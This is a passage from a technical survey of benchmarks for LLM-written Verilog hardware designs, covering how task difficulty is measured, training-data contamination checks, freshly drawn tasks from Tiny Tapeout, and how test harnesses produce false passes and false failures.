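Even the counting is unsettled. Yu and colleagues got 46 lines for RTLLM where this table has 38.

Pinckney and colleagues told CVDP's writers not to rely on lines or gates, and gave the example of a 32-bit 16-to-1 multiplexer. This circuit passes one of sixteen 32-bit inputs to its output, according to a four-bit selector. With the sixteen inputs side by side in one 512-bit signal, it takes a single line:

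```verilog
assign y = d[32*sel +: 32];
```

An engineer could also spell out every case:

```verilog
always @(*)
  case (sel)
    4'd0:  y = d[31:0];
    4'd1:  y = d[63:32];
    // ... thirteen more lines like these
    4'd15: y = d[511:480];
  endcase
```

The two versions describe the same circuit, and the second is about twenty times as long but not twenty times as hard. The keyword score has the same weakness, since a third version with sixteen separate `assign` statements would score far higher than the first.

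Counting gates after synthesis removes the effect of writing style, but it adds another distortion. Widening the multiplexer from 8 bits to 32 requires editing only a few numbers, yet it roughly quadruples the gates. A very small number of gates can also be hard to get right, as in the four-entry queue from the first section, where the bug was caused by one missing bit in a counter.

Some systems score above 95% on VerilogEval and below 40% on ChipBench. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system for writing RTL, attributes this to the 14-fold difference in average gate count between the two suites. Size probably contributes, but the suites also differ in where their tasks came from, whether modules contain other modules, and how long the tasks had been public. Agents also solved most of ChipBench's module-writing tasks later in 2026, although the gate count had not changed.

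Difficulty tiers also seem only loosely related to models' scores on analog circuits. *SGAnalog* (2026), a benchmark of circuits from open-source chips, sorts its tasks into tiers by transistor count. Five of seven models did worse on medium circuits than on small ones, but Claude Opus and Gemini did better on small circuits than on trivial ones. The trivial tier has only nine circuits, so one or two answers could account for that.

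### A ladder of designs

Purini, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *ArchXBench*, arranged 51 designs in six levels according to their architecture. The lower levels have simple arithmetic. The upper ones have deep pipelines, which split a calculation into stages so that a new one can start on every cycle, and complete accelerators. They gave four models of mid-2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1) five attempts at each design and published every result, so it is possible to count how many designs at least one model solved:

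| Level | Typical designs | Designs | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adders, multipliers, dividers | 18 | 17 |
| 2 | Pipelined arithmetic, one round of AES encryption | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | Floating-point arithmetic, iterative algorithms | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | Signal filters, pipelined floating-point arithmetic | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | Image processing, matrix multiplication | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | Complete accelerators | 9 | 1 |

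This is the closest any of these suites comes to testing whether difficulty labels predict failure, and on the whole they do. However, the abstract doesn't match the detailed results. According to the abstract, the best model, o4-mini, passes 16 of 30 designs, but the design-by-design results show it passing more than 20 in the first three levels alone. The abstract also has all models failing from Level 4 upward, which the table contradicts in three places.

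The levels do not always match how hard a design is for the models. No model solved the ordinary floating-point adder or multiplier in Level 3, yet Sonnet 4 solved the pipelined versions of both in Level 4, which should be harder. Sonnet 4 also solved the Level 6 core for encryption with AES, a widely used cipher, while every model failed the matching decryption core, even though both reference designs are 273 lines long. Every model also failed the Dadda multiplier, a Level 1 design that adds up partial products in an order that uses fewer adders.

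Purini and colleagues suspect that models handle AES encryption better than Dadda multipliers because AES code is more common on the internet. They also point to the specifications as a possible cause. Models did well on iterative algorithms such as gradient descent, where the task gave the exact equations, but the Dadda task left the model to recall the method. A small experiment supports this second explanation. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 write a matrix multiplier in C first and then translate it to Verilog, the result was correct except for the last row. So a fuller prompt can make a task easier without any change to the circuit.

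ArchXBench's levels also cover only one kind of difficulty. The benchmark leaves out designs dominated by control logic, such as memory controllers and bus interfaces, where the stall and handshake bugs described in the first section occur. Even a high level therefore doesn't show that a model can handle such designs.

*LLM-FSM* (2026) creates 1,000 state-machine tasks using an automatic generator with a difficulty setting. This gives far more tasks at each difficulty level than a hand-made set, though only for one type of circuit.

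### The origin of the tasks

Benchmark suites drawn from real chips are on average harder than those drawn from student exercises. Ghorab and colleagues took their tasks from Tiny Tapeout, a programme that puts many small open-source designs on a shared chip. RealBench and part of ChipBench also come from open-source projects. All of these modules are still far shorter than the industrial ones Yu and colleagues describe.

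However, you can tell little about an individual task's difficulty from where it came from. *NotSoTiny 26 07*, the second release of that suite, includes a module from a real chip for pulse-width modulation, a way of setting an average output level by switching a signal on and off. The reference solution is a nine-bit accumulator of about five lines, which is shorter than the average VerilogEval solution.

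That module is also hard, regardless of its size or origin, because NotSoTiny doesn't describe it to the model. The model gets the rest of the project and writes the missing module, and a formal tool checks whether its version behaves exactly like the original. A more common way to write this circuit compares a counter with the input, which produces the same average level but a different pattern of pulses. Unless the surrounding code reveals which method the designer chose, the model has to guess, and a good answer can fail. Some of NotSoTiny's difficulty is therefore guesswork that an engineer could avoid by asking a colleague.

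Researchers also set the difficulty by choosing which part of a suite to run. *Kolpona*, a study of small models, used only the 30 self-contained modules from ChipBench, leaving out the groups with submodules and processor parts. It also used the 78 single-turn specification-to-RTL problems from CVDP, the category in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had its second-highest pass rate in 2025.

### The failure rate of current models

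The most direct way to measure difficulty is to run several models on the tasks and label a task hard if most of them fail it. This method can't distinguish a hard task from one with a wrong answer key.

*RTL-BenchMT* (2026) uses agents to find and fix flawed benchmark cases. The agents run a range of models on a benchmark, collect the most common failures, read the design descriptions behind them, and revise the cases they find to be flawed. This is useful maintenance, but because the process starts from failures, it will seldom notice a task whose harness accepts wrong designs, so the revisions will mostly raise scores. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) describes a flaw that such a search should find. Its agent system, HORIZON, solved every task in several suites except one in ChipBench, and the paper traces that failure to a mismatch between the specification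 and the harness.

Failure rates also depend on the model being tested. *AgentDV* (2026) had models write tests for existing circuit blocks. On one block that computes message authentication codes, 73% of a Qwen model's tests passed, compared with 36% of Claude's, although Claude had the higher average across all nine blocks. Claude's tests exercised more of the design but failed more often, so how hard the block looks depends on the model and on what counts as success.

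### How filtering changed CVDP

CVDP is the best-documented case of a suite whose difficulty changed before release. The engineers wrote 1,313 problems, and 783 remained after filtering. The basic harness check described earlier removed 78, and a language model acting as judge removed the other 452.

The judge saw each problem with its reference solution and harness and gave it four scores from 1 to 10, for how clear the prompt was, whether the parts of the problem agreed with one another, whether the problem was in the right category, and whether the prompt described what the harness tests. Pinckney and colleagues dropped any problem whose combined score was below 8. None of the scores measured whether the easy, medium or hard tag was right.

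After filtering, average pass rates rose by about 3 points on the single-turn problems and 1.5 points on the agent problems, but the effect varied widely by task. The filter removed 84 of 131 debugging problems and only 8 of 102 code-completion problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pass rate rose by about 15 points on writing RTL from a specification and on modifying it, by 14 on improving code and by 11 on debugging. Its pass rate on writing testbench checkers did not change, although the filter had removed 45% of those problems.

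The checker results suggest that scores rose at least partly because the judge removed broken problems rather than hard ones. If it had simply removed whatever models find difficult, scores should have risen most where models were weakest, and the checker results don't show that. Claude's remaining failures on the checker problems also fell into two distinct groups instead of six, which fits with a cleaner set of prompts.

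However, the filter removed ambiguity that engineers have to deal with. The judge's instructions define a problem as ambiguous if a senior engineer couldn't solve it without several rounds of revision. Real specifications are often ambiguous in this sense. The one for the four-entry queue, for example, didn't state the cycle in which a value becomes available. A filtered suite therefore measures how a model performs with unusually clear specifications.

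### VerilogEval from 2024 to 2026

VerilogEval v2 has become less difficult for AI systems since its release. In its original evaluation, GPT-4o had the best score on writing RTL from a specification, with a pass@1 of 63%. The agent system VerilogCoder already reached 94% in 2024, and other agent systems have since passed 95%.

The suite has 156 problems, so a system that scores 94% leaves about nine unsolved. Systems that score 94% and 97% differ by four or five problems, which is too few to rank them.

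Single attempts improved more slowly. GPT-5.4 passed 82% of tasks in 2026 tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues. HORIZON's first pass in June 2026 reached 86.2%, and repeated repair then raised it to 100%. The harness has therefore accepted at least one machine-generated solution to every VerilogEval task, so the remaining single-attempt failures are not caused by impossible tasks. VerilogEval accounted for about 1% of the cost of HORIZON's whole run, and the CVDP code-completion problems for 27%.

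CVDP is also losing its difficulty, and faster. In March 2026, *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* still described frontier models' scores on it as relatively low and recommended it as a stress test. Three months later, HORIZON solved all of the CVDP problems it was given. Its first pass had solved only 23.9% of them, and only 3.8% of those that require a testbench checker. Parts of CVDP were therefore still hard in mid-2026 for a model that answers once, but not for an agent that could keep repairing its work.

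According to Wallstreetcn's *报道：英伟达、ChipAgents推出AI芯片设计评测*, ChipAgents head William Wang said the startup's new benchmark with NVIDIA is harder because it covers the complete chip-design flow. The best agent scored 16.6% on it. If CVDP is a guide, scores may not stay that low for long.

### Contamination

Some of the gains on old suites may come from models having seen the answers. VerilogEval's problems come from a public website for students, and many people have posted solutions. Contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data, is hard to establish because most developers don't publish that data, so researchers have to infer it from how the model behaves.

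*VeriContaminated* (Wang, Shao et al., 2025) applied two existing contamination detectors to VerilogEval and RTLLM. The first, CDD, checks whether a model is reciting an answer. In this study, the model answered each problem 50 times, and CDD measured how many tokens would have to change to turn one answer into another. It flags a problem if a good share of the answers are almost identical, as defined by a parameter α. The study set α to 0.05, which allows about one token in twenty to differ. When α is above 0.9, nearly any two answers count as the same, so CDD flags more than 90% of problems in both suites, and those flags are not evidence of recitation.

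The second detector, Min-K%, looks at the reference solution instead. The model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. The detector takes the K% of tokens that the model found least likely, a set $S_K$, and averages their log-probabilities:

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|S_K|}\sum_{i \in S_K} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

An unseen text usually has a few surprising tokens, which pull this average down. If even the most surprising tokens are fairly predictable, the model may have read the text before. The study set K to 20.

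These are some of its results on VerilogEval:

| Model | Flagged by CDD | Flagged by Min-K% | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99% | 97% | 37% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 10% |
| LLaMA 2 | 18% | 68% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 27% | 10% | 20% |
| GPT-2 | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The table does not quite support Wang, Shao and colleagues' conclusion that contamination explains why the two strongest models did so well. The detectors indicated that nearly every problem was in GPT-3.5's training data, yet it failed almost two thirds of them. One detector indicated that two thirds of the problems were in LLaMA 2's training data, yet it solved 4%. The detectors also disagree widely on every model except the two GPT models and the weakest systems.

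The simplicity of the problems can explain part of the result without memorization. A typical VerilogEval solution has 17 lines, and there are few ways to write a four-bit shift register. A capable model will write it the same way 50 times and assign the reference solution a high probability, whether or not it has seen that exercise. This would also explain why the 70B and 405B versions of LLaMA 3.1 had CDD rates near 100% at the strictest setting, compared with 20% for the 8B version. Wang, Shao and colleagues take the difference as evidence that larger models memorize more, but larger models are also better and more consistent.

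The evidence is firmer for models whose training data is public. The same study compared the benchmarks' reference solutions with the training sets of two specialised models, RTLCoder and VeriGen, and found close structural matches in both sets.

To see how contamination affects scores, the researchers trained LLaMA 3.1 8B further on each of those two datasets. On one VerilogEval problem, a shift register, the contaminated model reproduced the reference almost exactly, while the original model shifted in the wrong direction and declared an output that did not compile. They then applied a filter called TED, which discards the answers that look most memorized. Pass rates fell as the filter became stricter, as expected if memorized answers had been inflating the score. But TED discards the answers the model gives most consistently, which in a competent model are often correct, so the drop is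 larger than the share of passes that came from memory.

Later papers sometimes repeat the main finding without these limits. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026), a review, reports near-100% contamination for most commercial models, but the original study found that level in two, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now long out of date.

Newer checks have found less evidence of memorization. Wang, Liu and colleagues reworded VerilogEval's specifications and ran GPT-5.4 on both versions. Its score changed by 1.28 points, or two problems out of 156, and six problems passed only in the original wording. A model reciting answers to familiar prompts should have lost far more. The test can't rule out that GPT-5.4 learned the standard solutions from copies of the exercises, since it would recognise a multiplexer under any description. This hardly matters to an engineer who wants a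 multiplexer, but it does matter for blocks with no standard solution, and a high VerilogEval score was never good evidence that a model could design those.

*QiMeng-ChipV-RTL* (2026) used a simpler check for copying on RealBench, whose reference designs are public. After removing comments, module headers and routine syntax, only 14% of the lines in the generated code matched the reference, and many of those were declarations that any engineer would write. One generated module had entirely different code from the original but synthesized to a similar circuit. These results make line-by-line copying unlikely, though a model can memorize a design's structure without its text.

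On present evidence, contamination has a clear effect on small models trained on public Verilog collections and probably a modest effect on the strongest current models' VerilogEval scores. The suite's saturation is due more to better models and to agents that repair their own work than to contamination.

### New tasks with every chip round

Another remedy is to keep replacing the tasks. Tiny Tapeout runs two to five production rounds ("shuttles") a year, each with new designs. Ghorab and colleagues built NotSoTiny to draw tasks from these designs automatically, so that the tasks stay newer than the training data of the models it tests.

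The first release, in December 2025, started with 1,572 projects from seven rounds and kept those with source files, tests and a valid build description. Removing one module at a time from each remaining project gave 5,309 tasks. Because people often resubmit old designs with small changes, the next step removed near-duplicates. It broke each design into overlapping runs of five words and treated two designs as duplicates if they shared more than 70% of those runs. It kept only the version from the oldest round, which left 3,062 tasks.

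The last step had the largest effect. A formal tool compared each original module with itself, and only the 1,114 tasks where it could confirm the match survived. This guarantees that a correct answer can pass, but a design that the tool can't prove equal to itself is probably large or unusual, so the filter likely removed some of the hardest tasks.

Qwen3-Coder, a 480-billion-parameter model, scored highest, at 23.4%, although 86.8% of its answers were valid Verilog. All 11 models tested had open weights, so the results do not show what the strongest commercial models of the time could do.

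To test for contamination, Ghorab and colleagues compared Min-K% values on NotSoTiny and RTLLM, using 11 models from the second half of 2024. The values were consistently lower on NotSoTiny, which they read as a sign that the models had seen fewer of its solutions. They excluded very long modules to make the comparison fairer. But part of the gap would exist even if no model had seen either suite, because RTLLM consists of common circuits such as adders, which are predictable for any model, while NotSoTiny's Tiny Tapeout designs include games, music players and home-made processors.

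Their scores for individual rounds offer a different test, which they do not discuss. If memory were helping, the older rounds should be easier, because models have had more time to absorb them. These are the shares of tasks solved by three of the strongest models, with the rounds roughly in order of age:

| Round | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| TT06 | 18.0% | 14.6% | 7.4% |
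| TT07 | 28.4% | 20.6% | 19.2% |
| TT08 | 22.0% | 19.7% | 19.8% |
| TT09 | 28.3% | 23.8% | 31.8% |
| TT10 IHP-02 | 20.0% | 24.7% | 23.3% |
| TT10 IHP-25a | 28.6% | 20.7% | 18.2% |
| TTSKY25a | 19.2% | 21.1% | 16.6% |

The oldest round was the hardest for all three models. This is some evidence against contamination, which would tend to make older rounds easier. But scores from different rounds are hard to compare, because difficulty evidently varies a lot for reasons unrelated to age. For example, gpt-oss-120b's score ranges from 7% to 32% across rounds.

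The second release, in July 2026, has 1,146 tasks from nine newer rounds and shares no round with the first. The group plans a new release every six months. The July release came without model scores and referred readers to a leaderboard, so there is no published like-for-like comparison with December yet. A model that scores 30% on the July tasks may be better than one that scored 23% in December, or the new rounds may be easier. Running the same older model on both releases would show whether the new tasks are easier.

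New submissions can also contain old code. One July project includes a serial transmitter, a standard block that sends data one bit at a time, whose code closely resembles a tutorial that has been on the hobbyist site fpga4fun for many years. NotSoTiny's duplicate search compares Tiny Tapeout designs with one another, so it would not catch a module copied from elsewhere.

Tasks also stay fresh only until a known date. Tiny Tapeout (2026) closed submissions for one of the July rounds on 18 May 2026, and the release followed about two months later. The designs sit in public repositories, so a model trained on data collected after the closing date may have seen them. The first check is to compare the developer's stated training cutoff with that date.

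## What a passing test result proves

A pass means that the model's design gave the expected outputs on the inputs that the grading program, or harness, tried. Even on a new task, the harness can accept a wrong design (a false pass) or reject a correct one (a false failure). Audits published since 2025 have found enough of both errors to matter when comparing close scores.

### What the harness compares

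VerilogEval and ChipBench simulate a reference design and compare its outputs with those of the model's design, while RTLLM's testbenches contain the expected behaviour directly (Li, Mandell and Pan, *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement*, 2026). VerilogEval uses a fixed set of inputs, according to *VeriInteresting* (2026), a study of how prompts affect Verilog generation. Official grading for VerilogEval, RTLLM and CVDP uses only simulation. *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (2026) uses those three suites along with ChipVerilog, a suite of larger blocks whose grading adds a formal comparison with the reference design.

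Simulation can only sample a circuit's possible inputs. A 32-bit adder has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, and a simulator that tried a billion pairs a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. Registers add more cases to test because the output then depends on past inputs too. The four-entry queue from the first section takes ten input bits per cycle besides its reset, so it has 2^100 possible ten-cycle input sequences.

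Random inputs reach cases that a test writer would not think of, but they still miss rare faults. If a fault shows up on a share *p* of inputs, then *N* independent random inputs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. In a harness that draws 1,000 inputs, roughly as ChipBench does, a fault that appears for only one value of an 8-bit input escapes 2% of the time, and one that appears for only one value of a 16-bit input escapes 98% of the time. The timing of the inputs can matter more than their number, as with the queue's two-bit counter, which fails only if the receiver stalls.

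Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues found such faults when they re-examined designs that had passed the official harnesses. One processor core trapped (stopped with an error) on every store instruction whose address offset had bit 4 set. A sequence detector passed ChipBench's tests although it ignored the first bit after a reset. CVDP runs each harness once, so the team reran 399 passing designs with 40 random seeds each and found three more that were wrong. One was a stopwatch that failed on 21 of the 40 seeds and had passed its official run by luck.

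### Line coverage and RealBench

Coverage is the usual measure of how thorough a testbench is. *RealBench* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of each reference design the existing testbenches run. The average was 99.7% of lines for VerilogEval v2 and 96.0% for RTLLM v2, though the worst case was 59.1%. The paper then used a formal tool to compare each of GPT-4-Turbo's passing solutions to RTLLM v2 with the reference design, and the tool rejected 44.2% of them. Li and colleagues cite this figure as a result about LLM-generated designs in general, but it comes from one older model on one suite.

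High coverage did not prevent this because coverage records which lines ran, not whether the testbench checked their results. It is also measured on the reference design, so the tests may never enter some branches in a model's version. Coverage is more useful as a guide to writing more tests. In *AutoVeriFix* (2025), a language model writes the tests and can get feedback on what they left uncovered. With GPT-4 on RTLLM v2, the feedback cut the rate of false passes from 28.4% to 7.6%.

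RealBench, by Jin and colleagues, is meant to be a stricter suite. Its tasks come from four open-source blocks: an SD card controller, an AES encryption core, an AES decryption core, and the Hummingbird E203, a RISC-V processor. The reference designs average 241 lines for the 60 module tasks and more than 3,500 lines for the four system tasks. Jin and colleagues wrote the specifications by hand, with block diagrams, state diagrams, and tables of ports and registers, so that another engineer could write the code from them alone.

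In a module task, the model receives a description of any submodules, and the harness supplies correct versions of them. In a system task, the model has to write every module. The testbenches run every line of the reference design. For the formal check, the open-source tool Yosys turns the model's design and the reference design into gates, and Cadence's JasperGold tries to prove that they are equivalent.

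These are the scores on module tasks. The last column, calculated from the other two columns, is the share of testbench passes that failed the formal check.

| Model | Passed the testbench | Also passed the formal check | Passes overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with diagrams | 13.5% | 11.7% | 13% |
| o1-preview | 13.3% | 13.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.8% | 10.8% | 16% |
| GPT-4o, text only | 10.9% | 8.8% | 19% |
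| GPT-4-Turbo | 9.4% | 4.4% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.0% | 7.8% | 3% |
| RTLCoder 6.7B | 3.4% | 2.0% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.9% | 2.6% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.8% | 2.6% | 7% |
| CodeV 7B | 0.3% | 0.0% | 100% |

Jin and colleagues ran o1-preview only once per task because of its cost, so its 0% is based on eight passing designs. The other nine models had 20 attempts at each task, and about one in five of their designs that passed the testbench did not pass the formal check. That share varies too much between models for anyone to correct a testbench score by subtracting a standard amount.

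Every model scored zero on the system tasks, although up to 41% of DeepSeek-V3's attempts at them had valid syntax. Two agents built on GPT-4o, which could revise their code after feedback, also completed none of them. Formal pass rates averaged about 13 points lower on module tasks with submodules than on those without. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a historical baseline, but the gap between testbench and formal results depends on the tests as much as on the models.

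### Planted faults

A more direct way to test a harness is to give it designs that are known to be wrong. *GateTruth* does this by making small changes to a reference design, such as inverting a comparison, reversing a reset's polarity or deleting an assignment. It then runs the suite's own testbench on each altered version and counts how many the testbench rejects.

The audit covered 46 of RTLLM v2's 50 designs. The median testbench caught 74% of the planted faults. Thirteen testbenches caught all of them, and the other 33 caught less than 95%. Three caught none. Two of those three accepted a design with an inverted output, in one case an 8-bit adder with an inverted sum. The third was tested with only one type of fault, so its zero score is weaker evidence about the testbench as a whole.

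Testbenches for larger designs did worse. The median testbench caught 100% of planted faults in the third of designs with the fewest faults, and 61% in the third with the most, so the small designs don't explain why the suite looks weak. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the published totals don't separate out planted faults that leave a circuit's behaviour the same, which no testbench could catch.

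Planted faults also become less informative once test writers tune their tests to them. GateTruth revised ten testbenches in its own suite specifically to reach the 95% mark, and seven of them fell back below it under a later, stricter count.

GateTruth could not audit CVDP because it did not have the suite's reference designs. Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues instead planted faults in their own passing solutions and used a formal tool to discard changes that did not affect behaviour. CVDP's harnesses rejected 74% of 1,282 faulty versions of 189 designs. ChipBench's testbenches rejected 93% of 410 faulty versions overall, but the testbench for a processor's control registers rejected only 35%.

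CVDP's misses have several causes. Some harnesses hold each input steady for several cycles, test only one configuration, or draw too few random values. Others log a mismatch without failing the design. Six harnesses, including one that compares its own Python model with itself, cannot fail any design.

In *ChiProgramBench*, Gou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used faulty designs to validate their hidden tests before release. Agents can probe a running circuit only through its pins, and they must submit a gate-level circuit that behaves the same way. The 18 circuits come from open-source projects and range from about 4,000 to 648,000 cells. The hidden tests contain 2,808 cases and 37.3 million clock cycles, including stalls, interrupted operations and arithmetic extremes.

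To check these tests, the researchers made broken versions of the circuits. Each had an output one cycle late, an inverted address or output bit, a write signal stuck at one value, or corrupted internal data. Every broken version, including those with mild faults, failed at least one test case. The reference design scored full marks on every task, and an empty submission scored zero.

This is a better check than CVDP's original, which used no planted faults. But an output that is always a cycle late is easier to detect than a queue that loses data only when full, so the controls set a minimum standard. The tests are also uneven, running for 17.8 million cycles on the motor controller and fewer than 9,000 on the block cipher.

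Gou and colleagues treat the hidden tests as the specification, so a design that passes every case counts as correct even if another input would reveal a difference. They do not claim formal equivalence. Of 648 trials by six agents, 15.7% passed every case.

### Formal equivalence

An equivalence proof needs no chosen inputs. *NoTB* (Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of inputs can matter. For each of 70 CVDP tasks, it collected up to 20 designs from four model families and grouped those that behaved the same. If the largest group included all four families, it predicted that the group's designs were correct and checked this with CVDP's official harness.

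When designs were grouped by simulation, the accuracy of the predictions depended on which model had written the testbench. The predictions were right 43% of the time with testbenches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 84% of the time with testbenches from Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-OSS. On one encoder task, Claude's tests grouped 16 designs that passed the official harness with four that failed it. When designs were grouped by formal equivalence instead, 18 of 19 predictions were right. In the remaining case, all four families had produced provably equivalent designs, so either they shared a mistake or the official harness was wrong.

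An equivalence check tests whether a design matches the reference, which can be too strict when the specification leaves open the latency, the number of cycles between an input and its result. *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (2026) presents a benchmark in which agents speed up existing designs, often by adding pipeline stages. Its simulation check compares the old and new outputs at every delay from 0 to 16 cycles and passes the design if any delay gives a perfect match. This suits a task that permits extra latency, but if the specification fixed the latency, the same rule would pass a design whose results arrive too late.

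Undefined behaviour raises a similar problem. When the queue's `out_valid` is low, `out_data` can have any value, but a plain equivalence check would reject a design that put zeros there if the reference did not. ChiProgramBench compares data bits only when the signal that marks them as meaningful is high. Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues counted a difference as an error only if it occurred on permitted inputs while the output was defined.

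Jin and colleagues do not describe such a step, so some of the passes they overturned may come from designs that differ from the reference only where the specification allows it. This is more likely for the 44.2% on RTLLM, whose descriptions average 21 lines, than for RealBench, whose specifications average nearly 200 lines per module.

Equivalence tools can fail to complete on large designs because the number of states a circuit can reach grows so quickly with its registers, and they can also raise false alarms, as *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs* (2025) notes. When a proof is inconclusive, a benchmark must count the result either as a failure, which penalizes correct designs, or as a pass, which lets wrong ones through. Ghorab and colleagues avoided this choice in NotSoTiny by keeping only the modules that their tool could prove equal to themselves.

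Another solution is to limit the proof to a fixed number of cycles. Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues searched for differences within 20 cycles of reset. Twenty cycles is enough to catch the two-bit counter in the four-entry queue, but not the same mistake in a 64-entry queue, which takes at least 64 cycles to fill.

Even a completed equivalence proof shows only that a design matches its reference, and the reference can be wrong. *Verify the Verifier* (2026), a study of automatically generated checks, found open-source blocks that don't match their documentation. According to its documentation, one pattern generator returns its outputs to their inactive levels when software disables a channel. In the RTL, the channel stays active if software disables it before the pattern is complete. A model that followed the documentation would fail an equivalence check against this block.

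### False passes in official results

Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues made the most thorough count of false passes, examining all 448 of their ChipArc system's CVDP designs that passed the official harnesses. They needed substitutes for the reference designs. For code-improvement tasks, they used the original RTL, which the improved version has to match. For bug-fixing tasks in large repositories, they used the upstream file, which lacks the bug added for CVDP. For some other tasks, they compared two passing designs with each other, or compared a modified design with the original, excluding the requested change.

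At least 31 of the 448 designs (7%) were functionally wrong. The count is a minimum because the team could compare only 216 designs with a substitute reference. In the three groups of comparisons that did not involve excluding a requested change, 21 of the 71 with a definite verdict (30%) revealed a wrong design, although these tasks are not a random sample. In one debugging task, the agent's accepted fix left the planted bug in place, so the network receiver still marked every valid packet as an error.

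The team then turned the errors into short extra tests, which rejected 25 of 34 wrong CVDP designs, including three from a second run. AIChipBench also regrades designs after accepting them. With the extra tests, ChipArc's average on the 92 agent tasks fell from 88.7 to 87.3, and two rival agent systems lost about one task each, so the ranking did not change. On the 302 single-turn tasks, ChipArc's score fell from 286 to 275. Because the tests came from ChipArc's mistakes, they may miss errors that only the other systems make, so they cannot be used to tell which system has the fewest false passes.

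### False failures and wrong reference designs

False failures are easier to find, because an auditor can start with the tasks that no model solves. *RTL-BenchMT* took that approach, and engineers confirmed each flawed task. Li and colleagues instead checked every task in VerilogEval, RTLLM and the self-contained part of ChipBench for defects that affect whether an answer passes.

| Suite | Tasks | Flawed, according to RTL-BenchMT | Defective, according to Li and colleagues |
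|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval v2 | 156 | 8 | 4 |
| RTLLM | 50 | 5 | 8 |
| ChipBench, self-contained modules | 30 | – | 14 |
| CVDP, code completion | 94 | 4 | – |
| CVDP, specification to RTL | 77 | 5 | – |

Correcting the flawed descriptions changed scores by only a few points. GPT-4o gained 2.6 points on VerilogEval v2, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score changed by no more than 1.3 points on any suite. The problem is more serious in ChipBench, where nearly half of the self-contained modules have defects.

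Of the 26 tasks that Li and colleagues flagged, nine have a prompt that contradicts the testbench, nine have an unreliable testbench, and eight have an ambiguous prompt and a testbench that accepts only one reading of it. On the contradictory tasks, a pass counts against a design, because the model must depart from the prompt to pass. Gemini 4 Argon passed one of these nine tasks in a single call. The agent system MAGE, using the same model with feedback from the official testbench, passed eight.

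Different audits have found problems with RTLLM's divider task, `radix2_div`. When GateTruth ran the reference design through its own testbench, the design failed, returning hexadecimal 6400 instead of 1 for 123 divided by 123. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) traces the failure of its own solution to a handshake signal that the testbench requires but the specification never mentions. Li and colleagues also list the task as unreliable.

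The audits agree less about VerilogEval. For *EvolVE* (2026), a system that searches for better Verilog solutions, experienced chip engineers helped revise the suite. The revision removed initial values from the reference designs where hardware cannot reproduce them, and fixed undefined or disconnected outputs in the references for at least four problems. The corrected problems include 62 and 93, which Li and colleagues also flagged, and 116, which RTL-BenchMT lists as flawed but Li and colleagues count as sound.

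*A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* reports that in VerilogEval's Problem 99, the testbench refers to outputs that the reference design does not have, so the simulation stops before testing anything. Yet HORIZON reportedly solved every VerilogEval task. The two teams may have used different copies of the suite or different simulators, so published scores should be accompanied by the exact version of both.

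Simulators can also cause false failures on their own. *RTLReviewBench* collected 120 model-written designs that had failed their VerilogEval v2 testbenches. The team had removed tasks with incomplete or contradictory specifications. They inspected the designs with few mismatches and found that six, or 5% of the 120, were equivalent to the reference design. These six had failed because of details such as an explicit delay in the code or a signal that did not change at time zero, neither of which would matter in the finished circuit.

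### How much a pass is worth

The effect of false passes on a score depends on how good the model is. Suppose 60% of a model's designs are right, and the harness accepts all of those and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 designs, 60 right ones and 8 wrong ones pass. The reported score is 68%, and 60 of the 68 passes, or 88%, are right. If *r* is the share of designs that are right and *f* is the share of wrong designs that the harness accepts, then

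$$\text{share of passes that are right} = \frac{r}{r + f(1-r)}$$

The table varies both inputs:

| Designs that are right | Harness accepts 5% of wrong designs | Accepts 20% | Accepts 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 36% | 18% |
| 30% | 90% | 68% | 46% |
| 60% | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| 90% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

A strong model's passes are mostly right even with a poor harness, but a good harness may not be enough for a weak model. If the formal verdict is taken as the truth, only 4.4% of GPT-4-Turbo's designs on RealBench were right. The testbenches accepted only about 5% of the wrong designs, yet more than half of the designs that passed were wrong. On RTLLM v2, where GPT-4-Turbo scored 51.3%, the same calculation implies that about 29% of its designs were right and the harness accepted about 32% of the wrong ones.

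If the harness accepts every correct design and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, then a score of *P* means that (*P* − *f*) / (1 − *f*) of the designs are correct. With *f* at 20%, a score of 95% means that about 94% of the designs are correct, but a score of 25% means that only about 6% are. A score is informative when it is well above *f*.

A loose test harness also shrinks the gap between models' scores. If it accepts half of all wrong designs, models that are right 60% and 80% of the time score 80% and 90%.

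False failures make a pass less reliable only to a small degree, compared with false passes. If the harness in the first example also rejected 5% of correct designs, the score would drop from 68% to 65%, and 88% of the passing designs would still be correct. The larger effect is on the highest possible score, because even a perfect model could not score above 95%.

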